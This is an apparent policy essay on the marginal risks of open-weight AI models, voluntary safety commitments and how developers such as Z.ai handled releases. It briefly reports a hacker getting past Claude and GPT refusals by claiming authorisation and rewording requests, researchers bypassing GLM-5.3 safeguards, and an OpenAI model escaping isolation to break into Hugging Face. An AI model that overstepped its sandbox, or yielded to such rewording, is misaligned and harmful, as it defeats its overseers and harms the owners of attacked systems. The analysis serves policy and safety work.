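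| 3. Describe existing defences | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread | Companies layer their defences and pay people who report flaws |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Open models can learn a particular person's likeness, and non-experts can use the result | None known in early 2024 |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | Hard, because the models run on ordinary devices | Easier, because defenders can use the same tools |
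| 6. State the assumptions | Better safeguards on future models will not fix the ones already released | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and will use them |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images and low for the search for flaws. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps. Only one, on child sexual abuse material, covered every step. They concluded that the other six studies could not show on their own that open models had added risk, not that those studies were wrong.

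In the fourth step, it is easy to overstate the risk an open model adds by assuming that the closed alternative is safe. The open model adds less risk if an equally capable closed model has safeguards that are easy to get round. The framework covers only risks, so a developer still has to weigh the result against the benefits of release.

### Sexual images and fraud

The 2024 conclusion about sexual images has held up. People have since published tens of thousands of adapters for generating images of real individuals, the kind of use that worried Kapoor and colleagues. The mass use of Grok to undress women in images complicates the comparison between open and closed models, but xAI could tighten Grok's limits, while nobody can restrict an adapter already saved on a private disk.

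The framework gave no clear answer on fraud. The phishing study that Kapoor and colleagues examined did not consider whether personalised emails would get past the defences in email services and operating systems, and the study of voice-cloning scams barely compared open tools with closed ones. Of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, phishing had the largest increase from AI, mostly because models can personalise emails and gather information about targets. That is a reason to worry about AI and fraud, but it doesn't distinguish open models from closed ones.

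Open models probably add less harm through phishing than through sexual images. A good phishing email looks like ordinary business correspondence, which a closed model will write if the user doesn't reveal the purpose. A fraudster using an uncensored model doesn't have to hide the purpose and has no account for a company to close. Voice cloning may be more like sexual images, because a closed service can require proof that the speaker consented.

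### Cyberattacks

Since 2024, the evidence on how much open models add to the risk of harm has changed most for cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had used open models to find software flaws automatically. By autumn 2026, open models could build working exploits in controlled tests, so it is no longer safe to call the risk low.

But the closed models that criminals can already use have also improved. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He had so little skill that he edited his CV on a machine he was using for attacks, which revealed his full name, location and education to investigators. His requests were often vague, and the models filled in the technical details. He told the models the companies had authorised his work.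 In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got his answer by rewording the request.

Uren thinks the same man could now do this with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. If so, the open model would add privacy and a lower price, but not much ability. The added risk is greater for the most advanced hacking, because criminals had no easy access to Mythos Preview or a comparable closed model when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

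### Biological weapons

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not give people significantly better access to dangerous biological information than the internet did. They also thought information might not be the main obstacle. Researchers have since tested this in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half could use leading chatbots and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Both groups worked without guidance on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

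So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through each procedure. The chatbots were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but they ran without safety classifiers, so the result is a rough guide to what an uncensored model of similar ability would have added in 2025.

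The 2025 lab study may be a poor guide to 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Newer models were more accurate. The obstacle in 2025 was therefore partly a lack of practical skill and partly bad advice, which better models can remove. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts.

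Better laboratory performance does not necessarily raise the overall danger by the same proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold improvement. Presumably they expected other obstacles to remain, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.

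None of these trials compares open models with closed ones. The closest to a comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required the most advanced models to stay closed, developers protected them against misuse, and companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders. The experts judged these measures together, so the 0.4% doesn't show how much of the reduction came from keeping models closed. DNA screening would work just as well against someone using an open model.

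The provider of a closed model can at least act when it sees suspicious use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development.

### Why sceptics think the danger is overstated

Sceptics argue that the information is already available, that skills and materials are the real bottleneck, and that terrorists prefer simple methods. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) makes this case from the history of terrorism. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA controlled bombs with the Memopark, a cheap Swiss timer that reminded motorists when their parking was about to expire. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons but never demonstrated a serious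 ability to use them.

Glazzard and colleagues accept that AI speeds up propaganda and research on targets. They see much less evidence that it creates new kinds of attack or automates the messy process by which people become terrorists. They note that politicians warned about cyberterrorism for years, yet nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist group. They argue that worrying about imagined catastrophes takes up money and attention that could go to countering knives, vehicles and other weapons that terrorists actually use.

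If this argument is right, Δ*p* is small for terrorism, and few people will try the attacks where *D* is enormous. The argument is weaker for fraud and sexual images, which require no rare materials. Glazzard and colleagues also think that AI-assisted attacks by hostile states and organised criminals could be a far greater risk than terrorism.

Hadley replies, as before, that a private, unmonitored model is itself cheap and simple. He also says that small bits of help over a long conversation, such as correcting a misunderstanding or refining a choice of target, can add up even if the model never reveals a decisive secret.

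Hadley's point about privacy is hard to answer with evidence about whether models provide new information. An open model that taught a terrorist nothing new could still make an attack more likely to succeed by hiding the planning from a company that might report it. How much this matters depends on how often companies catch plotters now, and nobody has published a good figure for that.

Recent evidence on adoption also somewhat weakens the sceptics' case. In 2025, Wells tried to explain in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* why terrorists had been relatively slow to use AI. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) describes interviews in which former members told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich that AI had become part of routine operations. One former fighter said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The interviews show that a terrorist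 group found AI useful, but not that its attacks became deadlier or that it depended on open models.

### Small additions can accumulate

A developer can use marginal risk to justify almost any release, as long as each one adds only a little risk to the last. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. If each new model adds 5% to the risk from the one before, every release looks harmless, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times what it was at the start. The report's remedy is to decide in advance how much total risk is tolerable and to compare each release with that limit as well as with its predecessor.

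The comparison can also change after release. If a closed provider tightens its safeguards a year later, the open model becomes riskier by comparison, even though its weights haven't changed. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the comparison when circumstances change. They note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing alternatives. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

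### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking American policymakers to support open models. NVIDIA and Microsoft led the effort, and Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs also signed. The letter came a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, when politicians in Washington were talking about a crackdown on Chinese AI (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*).

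The signatories argue that open models let a start-up, hospital or university use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices for every task. Customers can adapt a model to their own work, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Competition should lower prices. Outside researchers can also examine an open model and find problems that its developer missed. Refusals by closed models make some of these benefits larger. In the test on bede.im, Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question about patients' samples on biosecurity grounds, and every open model answered it.

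The letter's signatories also concede the main drawback of releasing weights, which is that developers can no longer control them and "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They think the right response is to give defenders models as capable as the ones attackers use, and to avoid premature restrictions.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that companies' positions tend to match their business interests. NVIDIA sells more chips when more people run models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke them. Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models but added their names within days. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims rather than dismiss them.

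### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The signatories say only that defenders need comparable models. But attackers can download the same models, so security is a good argument for release only if defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

This is plausible for cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders have better access to their own systems than outsiders do. Defenders can search those systems for flaws first, and when a software maker finds a flaw, one update can protect every user. An attacker has to find a flaw the maker missed, or reach users before they install the update.

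GLM-5.3's results on Firefox suggest that attackers are getting faster at the second of these. A browser usually updates itself within days, but a hospital may leave an old machine unpatched for years because it has to keep the machine running. Open models therefore probably help organisations with good security staff and hurt those that update slowly, until the slow ones catch up. Murray and colleagues left improved defences out of their models, partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. Their figures may therefore be reasonable for the next few years but too pessimistic after that. Uren concludes that governments should put less effort into guardrails and more into securing their own and private companies' systems, which would help against both open and closed models.

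The argument fails for image abuse. A woman whose classmate makes a fake nude picture of her gains nothing from having her own copy of the image generator, and no software update can protect her. Researchers can use open generators to make examples for training detection software, which may help platforms find AI images. But detection happens only after someone has made the picture, and it does little when the classmate shares it in a private chat. The picture can also humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

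Kapoor and colleagues consider two defences feasible, removing the images from platforms and cracking down on models tailored to make them. Neither requires the public to have the weights of an image generator. The letter doesn't mention sexual images, although one of its signatories, Black Forest Labs, makes image models that people have adapted to depict real individuals. Open image models have other benefits, especially for artists and small businesses, but these mostly go to people other than the victims. A developer that cites security to defend releasing a coding model would need a different argument for an image model.

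## What voluntary commitments ask and which duties an open release can meet

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter conceded that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Two months later some of them, including Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, joined Anthropic and xAI in promising the White House that they would monitor their models "during training and deployment", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company that runs its own model can monitor both stages, but when a company publishes the weights, much of the deployment happens on other people's computers.

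AI companies have made several sets of voluntary safety promises since 2023. An open-weight developer can keep some of them as easily as a closed one can, but others depend on control over the model that the open-weight developer gives up when it releases the weights.

### Four sets of promises

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made commitments to the White House that were meant to make AI products safe before release. Eight more companies joined on 12 September. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the main duties as internal and external testing, security against hackers and disloyal staff, labels on AI-generated content, and sharing information about risks. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation covered the same issues, and they faced no set penalty for breaking them. Some of the commitments involved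 outside oversight, but AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) notes that they did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The July promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the industry's best at the time, with DALL-E 2 as the comparison for image generators.

On 23 April 2024 a group of AI companies adopted *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, a set of principles from two American non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, on child sexual abuse images. The companies promised to keep abuse images out of their training data and to address the danger of training an image model on both images of children and adult sexual content. They also promised to assess their models before hosting them, and to remove models built for abuse from their platforms and search results. They agreed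 to publish their progress, but nobody can penalise a company that falls behind.

Sixteen companies made the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which cover severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds, which are levels of risk the company would consider intolerable unless reduced. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below these thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the main check on the company is public criticism.

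The White House accord of 29 September 2026 mostly covers how a company supervises itself. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: controls covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems unprompted; an internal team that checks that the controls work; an outside auditor that checks them again; and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of these practices.

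The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed that each must form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A broken promise might still have legal consequences, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. But Duball notes that Trump did not include the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

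### What the 2026 accord leaves unclear

The accord does not mention open weights. All four of its layers apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, however they release them. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the accord's wording almost in full.

It is unclear what monitoring a model "during deployment" means for an open developer. The company might only have to keep testing its own copy, for example to see whether new tools make the model better at hacking, or it might have to watch how people use the model. An open developer can keep testing for as long as it likes, but it can't monitor use. The narrower interpretation fits the wording better, since the signatories promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of models, not the conduct of users.

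In the same layer, the signatories also promised to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. This promise is harder to reconcile with an open release, because anyone can remove the developer's safeguards once a model is public. The developer could argue that an altered copy is no longer its model, and lawyers might agree, but that would not reduce the harm to the owner of a hacked system.

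The government's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 would exempt open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the plan covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, although officials might later review open models that make a breakthrough. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework in September.

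The exemption is odd, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. If officials wait for a breakthrough before reviewing open models, thousands of people may already have copies of the model that made it. Officials may think American open models are too far behind to need testing; the best of them trailed the best closed models by about six months in December.

### Nine duties, before and after release

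The table covers nine duties that appear in these promises or follow from them. "2023" refers to the White House commitments of that year, "Thorn" to the principles on child abuse images, "Seoul" to the 2024 commitments, and "2026" to the accord.

| Duty | Where it appears | Can an open-weight developer meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | All four | Fully | The developer still controls the model and can delay or cancel the release |
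| Outside review | 2023, Seoul, 2026 | Fully, for the model itself | Outsiders can test the model before release, and anyone can test it afterwards |
| Protecting unreleased weights | 2023, Seoul | Fully | The duty ends when the developer publishes the weights |
| Marking AI-made content | 2023, Thorn, Seoul | Only until release | The developer can include a marking tool, but users can remove it |
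| Watching for misuse | Thorn, and 2026 if "monitoring" includes use | Not at all, for downloaded copies | The developer can't see what people do on their own machines |
| Fixing faults | 2026 | Only until release | The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it |
| Reporting incidents | 2023, Seoul | Only until release, apart from incidents that others bring to it | The developer has no usage records in which to find incidents |
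| Withdrawing a model | None directly | Not at all | The developer can delete its own page but not other people's copies |
| Not releasing above a risk threshold | Seoul | Fully | The developer decides while it still has control |

A developer that releases open weights can therefore keep promises that apply before release, but it can't fully keep those that require control over the model afterwards, regardless of its spending or sincerity.

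"Fully" in the table means only that the developer can meet the duty. A company could test a model with all its refusals working, publish the weights and truthfully say that it had tested the model before release. The 2023 signatories promised to test for misuse, but did not specifically promise to test versions that someone had tampered with. If the developer of an open model doesn't test such versions, its tests cover only the people who use the official version unchanged.

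Outside review is one duty that open developers can meet better than closed ones. A closed developer chooses its reviewers and what they may see, while anyone can examine an open model without permission. Open developers still need review before release, because a fault that outsiders find a week later is already in downloaded copies. The auditor that the 2026 accord calls for would have less to check at an open developer, because it is supposed to check whether a company's monitoring and detection are effective, and an open developer has neither for downloaded copies.

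The 2023 promise to protect unreleased weights was meant to prevent releases the company had not approved, so a planned publication doesn't break it. Protection still matters for an open developer, which may also have versions it never means to publish. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, it created models more dangerous than the one it released, and those need careful protection. A developer's control is imperfect even before release. Deutscher notes that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

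In 2023 the companies promised to mark audio and visual content, but not text. A developer can add an invisible watermark to pictures with a separate program or train the model to produce the mark itself. A user can delete the separate program. The trained mark is harder to remove, but someone with the weights can still fine-tune the model until the mark disappears. If most users leave the mark on, it helps to identify ordinary AI pictures. It is much less useful against forgers, who have the strongest reason to remove it, and a missing mark does not show that a picture is real.

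A developer can still fix faults and report incidents after release. It can publish a better version, warn people about the old one and offer a reward for finding problems. It can also pass on what it learns from the police, journalists or users. Casper and colleagues suggest that researchers develop better ways to trace where models came from and study how they spread. This would give developers a rough picture of how an open model is used, but it wouldn't identify the people misusing it.

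No set of promises includes a general duty to withdraw a faulty model. The Thorn principles include a narrower duty, under which companies remove models built for child abuse from their own platforms. But a company sometimes has to withdraw a model to keep another promise. If it finds after release that its model is above a risk threshold and no safeguard can bring the risk down, it has to stop offering the model. If an open developer did this, every existing copy would still work.

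### When a threshold rules out open weights

Under a threshold promise, a company can be barred from publishing a model but still allowed to sell access to it. Suppose a company scores how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, on a hypothetical scale from 0 to 100, and sets its threshold at 50. The model scores 15 with refusals and filters working, but 60 once they are removed.

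A closed developer that has good reason to think its safeguards will hold can count them and offer the model with a score of 15. An open developer has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, so it must use the score without them, which is 60. If it can't bring that score below 50, the Seoul promise obliges it not to publish the weights, though it could still offer the model as a hosted service.

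The open developer also has to look further ahead, so it needs a margin that a closed developer can do without. Suppose the stripped model scores 42 today, but better tools and training methods add four points a year. It would reach the limit of 50 after two years. A closed developer could then test the model again, tighten its safeguards or retire it, but an open developer can decide only once, before release. If it expects people to use the model for three years, it should publish only a model that scores below 38 today. Any real forecast would be much less neat than these numbers.

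In 2025, closed developers reported that their models were approaching critical risk thresholds, according to Casper and colleagues. The estimates they cite put open models 6 to 12 months behind at the time, so they expected open models to reach the same levels soon.

A developer whose model exceeds its threshold has options other than keeping the weights private forever. It can publish a smaller model, or filter dangerous material out of the training data and publish the resulting model, since missing knowledge is harder to restore than a refusal is to remove. It can also stage the release, giving a few vetted users access first and publishing the weights later. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can still change its safeguards or plans. But a staged release reveals problems only while it lasts. If the stripped model still scores 60 at the end, the delay has given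 defenders time to prepare but has not made the weights safe to publish.

One objection to withholding a model is that it achieves little if a rival has already published one just as dangerous. Under the Seoul commitments, a company can define its thresholds by estimated risk rather than by capability alone, so it could count only the risk that its own release would add. Counting only added risk is reasonable for a single decision, but as a general rule it would let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

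A more basic weakness is that companies write their own thresholds. In the example, a threshold of 70 would permit the release, and a vague one would permit almost anything. METR made a similar complaint when OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for its "High" level. The promise restricts an open developer only if the threshold is specific enough for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed it and the company doesn't count safeguards that users can remove.

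The signatories of the 2026 accord promised to monitor dangerous capabilities and correct problems, but they set no such threshold for stopping. A company that signed only the accord could find that its model is very good at hacking, tell its board and publish the weights anyway. The board might object, and giving it that chance is much of the purpose of the fourth layer.

### Handing duties to hosts and service providers

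Supporters of open weights can reasonably reply that the developer doesn't have to do everything itself. Many people use a model that a company runs for them instead of downloading one, and that company can filter requests, keep logs, mark pictures, report incidents and replace a faulty version for all its customers at once. A site that only stores files can do less, but it can delete a model, put a warning on the model's page or point visitors to a newer version.

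The Thorn principles already work partly this way. They cover other people's models as well as a company's own, and a site that adopts them promises clear rules against models that generate child abuse material. The other promises mostly concern a company's own models and bind only the companies that signed them. A service provider that has signed nothing owes the developer only what the licence requires.

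A developer could fill this gap with a licence that lets companies run the model for customers only if they keep the filter on, report serious incidents and switch to corrected versions within a set time. Black Forest Labs already makes filters a condition for one of its models, and established companies would probably comply with such terms. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 contain no such conditions, which is partly why companies choose models released under them.

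The arrangement would also cover ordinary users better than dangerous ones. Suppose a million people use a model, 900,000 of them through companies that run it. Suppose also that 1,000 of the million want to abuse it, and 300 of those use the companies. Monitoring would then cover 90% of users but only 30% of would-be abusers. It would still be worth doing, because 300 people is a lot and some of the others might not bother to set up the model at home. But the developer could not honestly promise that somebody is watching for misuse.

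How well this works depends heavily on the size of the model. Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 have to rent the hardware or go through a company. Abusers need to do neither with an image model that runs on a gaming graphics card. Service providers could therefore take over a useful share of the later duties for the largest language models, which are the most capable at hacking, but they could do much less about sexual images.

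Casper and colleagues point out that it is also hard to decide who is responsible for a harm, because open models are often modified and redistributed many times, in several countries. A developer in France might publish a model that someone in Brazil alters and a company in Singapore runs for a customer in Canada. If the company finds a serious fault, it may not know whether to tell the original developer or the person who altered the model, and perhaps neither has promised to act.

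Monitoring requests also reduces the privacy that attracts users to open models. A hospital may accept a provider's own checks but object if the provider sends the hospital's requests to the developer. Providers could protect some of that privacy by reporting only serious incidents, with names removed.

Hosts and service providers can therefore do part of the work, but the developer can't promise that they will. It could choose its official partners carefully and publish their names. After the first download, though, anyone can offer the same model somewhere else.

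### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a company has signed the 2023 commitments and is about to publish an image model with a filter for sexual content that users can switch off. Stability AI, a real company, released such a model in 2022 and signed the commitments in September 2023.

The company first has to decide whether its promises cover the model. If DALL-E 2 is a fixed benchmark, the promises cover any image model that is more powerful overall, as most new ones are. If the benchmark rises as the technology improves, they cover only models more powerful than everything already available, and the company's may be exempt. Suppose the company accepts the first, stricter interpretation.

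The company tests the model with the filter on and with it off, as some users will run it. The filter blocks 98% of requests for sexual images of real people, but without it the model produces most of the requested images. Outside testers get similar results. The company also guards the weights carefully until launch. So far it has kept every promise, although the tests show that the filter works only when users leave it on.

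The 2023 commitments set no risk threshold, so the company can publish the model despite the second result. If the company had promised not to publish an image model that readily makes such pictures without its filter, it would have to retrain the model or keep it on its own servers.

In July 2023, companies promised to develop ways of marking content from their own publicly available systems. Suppose one of them releases an image model with a program that adds an invisible watermark to each picture, and within hours somebody shares a version with the watermark and the filter removed. Whether the company has broken its promise depends on whether that version counts as its own system. The company can fairly say that it doesn't, because its own system marks every picture and the altered version is a program on a stranger's computer. But that reading doesn't help a woman who is trying to prove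 that a picture of her is fake.

Three months later a charity tells the company that people are using the model to undress classmates in photos. The company also offers the model as a service on its website, where it can search the logs, close accounts and improve the filter the same day. It has no records for the downloaded copies. Because it promised to share information about risks, it passes the charity's warning to other developers. It also publishes version 1.1 with the worst abilities weakened. Most businesses upgrade, but the people undressing classmates keep using version 1.0.

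The company then asks the main hosting sites to delete version 1.0, and two agree. New users find that version harder to get, but existing copies and many altered ones remain. Several companies that run the model for others switch to version 1.1 because their contracts require it, so the later duties affect some users the developer could not have reached alone.

The company kept its promises, or can reasonably argue that it did, and the abuse continues. If it had also adopted the Thorn principles, it would have had to address the presence of both children and adult sexual content in the training data before launch. Removing the sexual content would have protected children better than the filter did, although a determined user could still restore the model's ability to generate it by fine-tuning.

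## What developers of open-weight models have promised and done

Of eight developers that publish well-known open models, two have signed all four sets of commitments and two have signed none.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Thorn principles, 2024 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Black Forest Labs | No | No | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
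| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Yes | No | Yes, after the summit | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | No | Yes, under its old name, Zhipu | No |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No | No |

Black Forest Labs launched in August 2024, after the first three lists came out, which partly excuses its absence from them. It could still have joined late, as NVIDIA did with the Seoul commitments.

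The Seoul commitments are the easiest to check because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI have each published one. Mistral and Z.ai missed the deadline. In 2026, about a year late, Z.ai co-wrote a general framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI.

### Stability AI and Black Forest Labs

Stability AI removed sexual images from its training data before it signed any commitments. In its October 2024 model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5, the company says it tested for certain harms, mainly in English, but gives no results. In July 2025 it tightened its acceptable-use policy to forbid sexually explicit content. The policy gives Stability grounds to act against a business that breaks the rule, but has no effect on copies of the model on private disks.

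Black Forest Labs has signed none of the four, yet it has told the public more about its safety work. It described restrictions at every stage of FLUX.2 and reported how the model compared with its rivals in outside tests, though it chose which results to publish. The missing signature still matters a little, because the company could stop testing without breaking a promise.

### Meta, Mistral and NVIDIA

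In a framework published in February 2025, Meta said it would not release a model it judged to be "high" risk and would stop developing one it judged to be "critical" risk. Two months later it released Llama 4 with a model card that describes adversarial testing for chemical and biological weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. The card mostly gives Meta's conclusions without the figures behind them, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to a threshold.

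Meta has since become more reluctant to publish weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. By August 2026, Meta had appeared to abandon open models but now seemed ready to return with one called Muse Spark, according to *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here* (Knight, 2026). It's hard to give the safety promises much credit for the pause, because keeping a model closed also stops competitors from using it for free.

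Mistral released its first chat model with no moderation, but has since signed two sets of commitments and published a filter that other developers can use.

NVIDIA, which released the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026, also offers developers a free tool, garak, that probes language models for weaknesses. Offering this tool doesn't show how NVIDIA's own models behave after someone has tampered with them.

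When Kimi K3 made the question of restricting open weights more urgent in July 2026, all three companies and Black Forest Labs signed the letter asking Washington not to restrict them prematurely. Every model developer among the original signatories already published weights (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026). By early August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Five of the eight developers therefore put effort into publicly opposing early limits while open models were becoming much better at hacking. Doing so broke no promise, and they may be right about the limits.

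### OpenAI and Moonshot

OpenAI published the most serious test of an open release, its attack on gpt-oss, and postponed the model to do more testing. It now gives its models' strongest hacking abilities only to vetted defenders, but at the end of July 2026 it disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved the work into other teams. A few weeks later, the company's president admitted that it had underestimated its models' cyber skills (The Next Web, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*). The order of events doesn't prove a connection, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face before the reorganisation. However, the reorganisation leaves it unclear who would run another test like the one on gpt-oss.

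Moonshot has signed none of the four, so there is no promise to hold it to. It published K3's weights even though the British and American institutes had just found that the model's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

### How Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Z.ai wrote in the model card that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole increase in cyber capability came from post-training. On ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's models were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, GLM-5.2 completed 39 of 869 tasks within the longer time limit and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

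Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it did not plan for the model to improve so much at exploiting them. Given that training, the improvement should not have completely surprised the company.

During the wait, selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings. According to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added three layers of protection: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The company also promised to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users under a "trusted access" programme. It offered to audit selected open-source projects to help defenders, and launched a service that scans code for flaws. It said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high.

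The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 25 August, three days early, according to the Italian technology company noze, or on 28 August, according to KIberblick. The delay lasted 11 to 14 days. By 2 September, people had downloaded the official files 94,403 times and one compressed version 74,544 times. KIberblick says the model needs at least 217 GB of memory, which is more than a gaming computer has but is available on a rented server.

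Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights. He is probably right, though Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so he isn't a neutral judge of how well the delay worked. Moonshot had also offered K3 as a hosted service before publishing its weights, apparently without giving safety as the reason.

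The model card explains in detail how Z.ai measured the model's abilities, including which websites the model could reach during the tests, but gives no results from the safety tests. Outsiders cannot tell what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed anything as a result.

The other gap is GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with about 320 billion weights. DeepLearning.AI reported that Z.ai had released Flash's weights but not yet those of the main model, so Z.ai seems to have delayed only the main model. Flash may be much worse at hacking, and the sources that describe the delay give no hacking scores for it. But it had 441,348 downloads by 2 September, nearly five times as many as the main model.

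### What two weeks can achieve

A delay can give the developer time to improve the safeguards, give defenders a head start, and let the developer change its mind.

Z.ai screens and monitors GLM-5.3 requests on its own servers, but people who download the weights can leave out these safeguards and don't have to apply for "trusted access". Only the training to reject malicious tasks remains in the downloaded model, and by late September the Anthropic researchers were getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their attempts. Z.ai had acknowledged at launch that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model.

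The two-week delay helped defenders somewhat, but it is short for repairing software. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. If a partner found a serious flaw on the third day of the delay and the maker needed a month to correct it, the weights would come out almost three weeks before the correction, which customers would still have to install. Anthropic's selected defenders had Mythos Preview for more than four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

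The delay also looks small next to the gap between open and closed models. AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If so, another two weeks would lengthen the gap by roughly 7% to 12%. The extra time is worth having if it costs the developer little, and Z.ai could sell access to the model in the meantime.

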